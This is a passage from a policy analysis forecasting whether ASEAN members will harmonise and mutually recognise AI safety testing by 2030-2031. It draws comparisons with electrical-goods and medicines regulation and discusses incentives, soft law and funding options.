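| 2030 | At least three members accept ASEAN's template instead of a national form | Medicines dossier, which took five years to go from adoption to full use | 25% |
| 2030 | ASEAN endorses an international AI standard for members to adopt | Electrical goods and cars | 60% |
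| 2030 | At least two members accept each other's AI test reports for some product | 2002 electrical arrangement | 30% |
| 2030 | All 11 members sign an arrangement to accept AI test reports | The ten-year waits above | 5% |
| 2030 | Members with compulsory AI testing still differ on which systems need it | Every product sector | 95% |
| 2031 | All 11 members apply one pass mark for the safety of general AI models | Medicines dossier, which leaves the amount of evidence to each country | Under 3% |

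### Where the forecasts come from

A common report format is a realistic early goal because ASEAN would not have to invent one. The NAAIMES guide already lists what testers should record. The Hiroshima code also has a reporting framework, under which 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, finds substantial variation across those reports. Drug companies found similar variation when using the common ASEAN dossier. Agreeing on shared terms may take longer than agreeing on a format, since ASEAN's cybersecurity teams have trained together since 2006 and still use different definitions.

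A few willing governments will probably accept each other's test reports first, as happened with electrical goods, where any two could begin without the rest. It is doubtful whether the first two will both be in ASEAN. Singapore signed all six of its agreements on cybersecurity labels with partners outside the region, and it already tests AI models with nine other governments, none of them in ASEAN. Within ASEAN, bank software is a likely starting point. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) notes that Viet Nam's law classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, with compliance due in September 2027. Singapore and Indonesia have no such law, but their bank regulators have both issued guidance on AI.

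ASEAN members can agree on a pass mark when the rest of the world already has one. For example, they compare generic drugs with the originals using the same 80 to 125 percent range, which they took from international practice. No such pass mark exists for general AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Software that reads chest X-rays is a better candidate for a shared threshold, but the chance that ASEAN will adopt one from elsewhere for a product like that by 2031 is perhaps 15 percent.

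The forecast that national differences will persist is the safest in the table and the least informative, because countries already differ before any common rule exists. Kristina Fong's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, published by FULCRUM, describes how Viet Nam borrowed the EU's risk-based approach but used fewer categories and left prohibited systems out of the scale. Thailand also used the EU's AI Act as a template, then decided that its draft needed refining to suit local conditions. The draft lets the authorities for each sector decide which uses are high-risk, so the same use could be classed as high-risk in a Thai bank but not in a Thai hospital. ASEAN's guides do not remove these differences, because they do not override any member's laws, as *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

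Fong also gives the best evidence that alignment will come from outside the region. Most of the principles in the region's AI documents come from the OECD, the EU, UNESCO, NIST and ISO, so the documents are fairly consistent. ISO is the most likely of these to supply a testing standard, because ASEAN's standards committee has chosen from ISO and IEC texts for decades, and a government that adopts one does not have to side with Washington or Beijing.

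Woo and Yeoh report in *The Balancing Act* that testing skills are scarce across the region. They work at the Malaysian centre that studied whether AI Safe was feasible, so they have some interest in finding a gap the network could fill, but nothing in the joint testing exercises contradicts them. Baharudin reports that Singapore plans to invest in shared language models and governance toolkits for the region. The secretariat will probably be in Kuala Lumpur, with most of the difficult testing done in Singapore. Simpler work should spread further. Indonesia has at least four of ASEAN's listed electrical laboratories, presumably because there was enough paying business to support them, and Viet Nam's compulsory assessments could create similar business in Ha Noi. Evaluating answers in Khmer or Lao should also involve Cambodia and Laos, where most of the people who can judge them live.

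### Is AI too different from a lamp?

These forecasts assume that governments will treat AI tests somewhat as they have treated tests of lamps and medicines. AI differs from those products in at least four ways, most of which make harmonisation harder.

AI testers have no settled standard like the one lamp-makers had in CISPR 15. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* notes that software for aircraft, medical devices and cars must pass established checks before release, unlike AI agents. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, notes that the EU has postponed some AI obligations because the technical standards for showing compliance are not ready. If the EU can't finish them on time, ASEAN is unlikely to do it first. ASEAN's talks on health supplements, the one earlier sector without a single outside standard to adopt, took 17 years.

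The gap should narrow, though, and a region that waits can copy the finished text. Singapore would like a global body to write it. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the country's foreign minister gave two models for such a body, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The ITU mostly publishes technical standards that governments may adopt or ignore, so an AI version would give ASEAN standards to endorse. The IAEA sends inspectors, so an AI version might do some of the testing itself.

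Local producers held up the supplements standard, but few companies in Southeast Asia build the largest AI models, so a strict test of those models would threaten fewer local jobs. Having the main developers abroad can also make testing harder, because a company like OpenAI can turn off a model's safeguards for British testers and refuse to do the same for testers from Laos.

Kashyap proposes regulating the bank or hospital that uses the model. Viet Nam's law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to keep a local contact point, and some must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative. If a provider ignores the law, the regulator can still hold a Vietnamese bank that uses its system responsible for checking what it bought. Two days before the law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium. The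 law took effect on schedule. This is only modest evidence that a single country with a mid-sized market can set its own terms, because the law already gave existing systems at least a year to comply.

According to Fong, Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, accounted for about 30 percent of global use at the end of 2025, up from 13 percent at the start of the year. A laboratory in Ha Noi can test a downloadable model without asking the developer for access. But a bank that downloads a model may have no contract with its developer, and so no way to demand test records or notice of a flaw.

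AI models change quickly, which makes recognition harder. The last two joint drug reviews that ASEAN finished took seven and nine months, and in that time a developer may have replaced the model. A certificate valid for three years, which the electrical treaty allows, would make little sense for a chatbot. But a test method can stay useful much longer than a test result, and a laboratory can often rerun an automated test in hours. To limit retesting, regulators could borrow from ASEAN's guideline on changes to approved medicines and agree that a change to the safety filters requires a new test but a change to the menu does not. Disagreements are likely, since drug regulators in the region put the same change into different categories.

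Finally, a company can offer a model online without sending anything through a port, so customs officers cannot hold it as they can a suspect electrical appliance. Border delays gave exporters of electrical goods a reason to want mutual recognition. A chatbot company that can reach all eleven countries without any test faces no such delays and has no reason to lobby for a test.

Regulators can regulate the AI that hospitals, banks and ministries use through those institutions, because they have licences, budgets and addresses. The comparison with product safety mostly holds for software sold to such buyers, but it is much weaker for a general chatbot that people use on their phones.

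### Which parts of AI testing tempt governments to cheat?

A non-binding text should be enough to harmonize many parts of AI evaluation, such as names for model versions, layouts for test logs and forms for reporting incidents. These are coordination games, because governments gain little from having their own versions and lose the ability to compare results. But members would need to adopt the text before each has trained its staff on a different partner's system.

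Governments may still disagree about how strict the tests should be. One that hopes to attract AI companies may prefer a lenient test, or may keep quiet when a local product fails. Mutual recognition would increase the temptation, because if a pass from one laboratory gave access to every market, developers would look for the most lenient laboratory. Its host country would collect the fees, while neighbouring countries would share the risk.

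In the charger example, a government that expected its neighbour to notice cheating at once kept its word if it gave next year's payoff a weight *w* of at least 0.5. If the neighbour has only a chance *q* of noticing each year, the minimum becomes

*w* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the weight must be at least 0.91, which a minister facing an election would find hard to meet. The minimum falls to 0.67 when the chance is 50 percent.

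AI tests may be easier for other countries to check than charger inspections. A careless factory inspection leaves few traces, but an AI test can leave a complete record of every question and answer, which a neighbouring country can grade again. This advantage disappears if the laboratory keeps the record secret, as it might have to for tests on hacking or biological weapons.

Elsewhere the problem is capacity. Woo and Yeoh list red teaming, benchmarking and threat modelling (working out who might misuse a system, and how) among the skills in short supply. Some members also lack more basic things. Fong found that Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had not yet put personal data protection laws into effect. Only about a third of Timor-Leste's people used the internet in 2023. A penalty for failing to test advanced AI would not help a government in that position. It needs training, money and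 permission to use someone else's laboratory, and its neighbours need its help with local languages.

### Useful flexibility, or only the appearance of oversight?

Experts on the region disagree about whether non-binding rules suit AI. In *Soft but Ethical*, Trajano and Ang (2025) say such rules give regulators flexibility and make national systems easier to connect, though they also see challenges. In a brief for NBR, an American research institute on Asia, Trajano points out that ASEAN has no parliament to pass binding laws but thinks harmonisation is "not out of reach". ISIS Malaysia argues that a shared network may be more practical than a separate safety institute in every country because members' resources differ so much. Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way* calls the region's approaches "nuanced and pragmatic."

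Trajano's example of successful coordination is ASEAN's cybersecurity strategy, which did little to align product rules. The strategy is good evidence that AI Safe could help governments learn from each other, but not that they will end up with the same tests.

CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* emphasises that neither ASEAN guide has an enforcement mechanism. *From Paper to Practice* (2024), a book about the first guide, accepts that a light touch gives companies flexibility but warns that it could also make the guide ineffective. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) argues for binding regional rules, while FULCRUM's *Beyond the Guide* proposes targeted binding measures alongside the voluntary advice.

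The evidence is mixed. Brunei had no AI policy before ASEAN's guide came out. In 2025 it published its own guide and cited ASEAN's as a key influence, though it would have faced no penalty for doing nothing. A free, ready-made text is most useful to a small government that has not started writing its own, and several members are still in that position.

Voluntary guidance can also be mistaken for binding rules. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes both ASEAN's expanded guide and a South Korean law as introducing "pre-deployment evaluation requirements" for AI models. ASEAN's guide is voluntary, so it doesn't require evaluation, and the report's 2026 edition calls it non-binding. If an expert panel can blur the difference, a hospital manager choosing software could too. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) recommends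 judging a policy's detail separately from its legal force. Its example is Singapore's AI framework, which gives organisations specific practices to follow but creates no penalties of its own.

Binding law would not be enough on its own either. In 2002, ASEAN's members signed a treaty on smoke from forest fires, but Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014.

Singapore's bank supervision suggests that both camps overemphasize the legal status of the text. In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published good practices. Kashyap explains that MAS can't fine a bank for departing from these practices. But it licenses and inspects banks, so it can check whether they follow the practices and scrutinize those that don't more closely. A voluntary ASEAN text on AI testing could work the same way if national regulators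 used it when inspecting banks and hospitals. If they don't, the critics are probably right.

The Lowy Institute sees the voluntary approach as a possible stopgap that could lead to one of three outcomes. The principles could develop into common norms, members could split between European, American and Chinese models, or the region could end up with a hybrid. The hybrid looks most likely. Members would share vocabulary, forms and one or two international standards, but each country would decide which systems need testing.

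### What would change the forecast?

Five changes could make recognition of AI tests more likely without giving ASEAN a court.

The "ASEAN minus X" approach could let willing members start early under the new digital agreement, as they did with the 2002 electrical arrangement. Cepeda reports that Singapore's deputy prime minister gave the example of a few countries opening data flows in particular sectors. Singapore and Malaysia could do the same for tests of bank software. If two members announced such a pilot in 2027, the chance of mutual acceptance by 2030 would rise from 30 percent to perhaps 60 percent. They should avoid requiring every member to ratify, as the 2005 electrical treaty did.

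AI Safe can't easily set conditions for membership as ICH does, because all 11 ASEAN members already belong and the plan that the US-ASEAN Business Council described has a governing council of senior ASEAN officials. But a technical group inside the network could set conditions. For example, it could require a government to run a shared benchmark and publish its methods before helping to write the next one. This would work only if governments wanted to join the group, and the best incentive it could offer for now is probably access to Singapore's tools or to a developer's unreleased models.

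**Peer assessment of testers.** The accreditation bodies behind ASEAN's electrical laboratories review each other's work, and the lighting round-robin compared actual measurements. AI testing laboratories could exchange a random sample of transcripts each year and regrade them without seeing the original grades. This would raise the chance of detecting a lenient laboratory, and that chance seems to matter a great deal in the formula above. It would also expose honest mistakes, such as an AI grader that misreads Vietnamese. Of the five, this is the cheapest way to find out whether recognition is justified.

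Public purchasing rules could encourage common AI testing. Regulators had a reason to join ICH because medicine buyers used WHO's "stringent" label. Governments also buy a great deal of software, and a health ministry can refuse to buy an untested system without a new AI law. Kashyap suggests contract terms that would suit such a purchase: advance notice of updates, a deadline for reporting incidents, cooperation with inspections and a right to suspend use. If several ministries asked for the same test report in the same format, even developers with no office in the region would have a commercial reason to produce it.

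Buying together would also give small countries more bargaining power. Malaysia's prime minister told the November summit that global technology companies must not dictate how AI develops or how countries govern it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). Phar and Li (2026), in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, argue that a crisis line between Washington and Beijing will not protect Southeast Asia. Common purchasing rules would be a practical response to both concerns. However, Rajah & Tann Asia's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* lists source-code protection among the digital agreement's subjects. In other trade agreements, such clauses generally stop governments from demanding a product's code as a condition of sale, often with exceptions for regulators. Testers can question a chatbot without its code, but a clause with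 only a narrow exception could hinder deeper inspection.

**Pooled funding.** Singapore's US$10.1 million for the regional cybersecurity team, split equally among 11 members over ten years, would be about $92,000 per member per year, which even Timor-Leste could probably afford. A laboratory that tests the most advanced models costs far more. Britain's institute spends tens of millions of pounds a year, and an equal share of even $30 million a year would be about $2.7 million per member. ASEAN would need unequal contributions, fees from developers, or an outside sponsor, as WHO has been for the joint drug reviews. Japan would be the obvious candidate because it already supports the AI testing programme. Its money could pay for graders and test questions in languages that commercial developers neglect, which would give the poorer members something of their own to contribute to a shared test.
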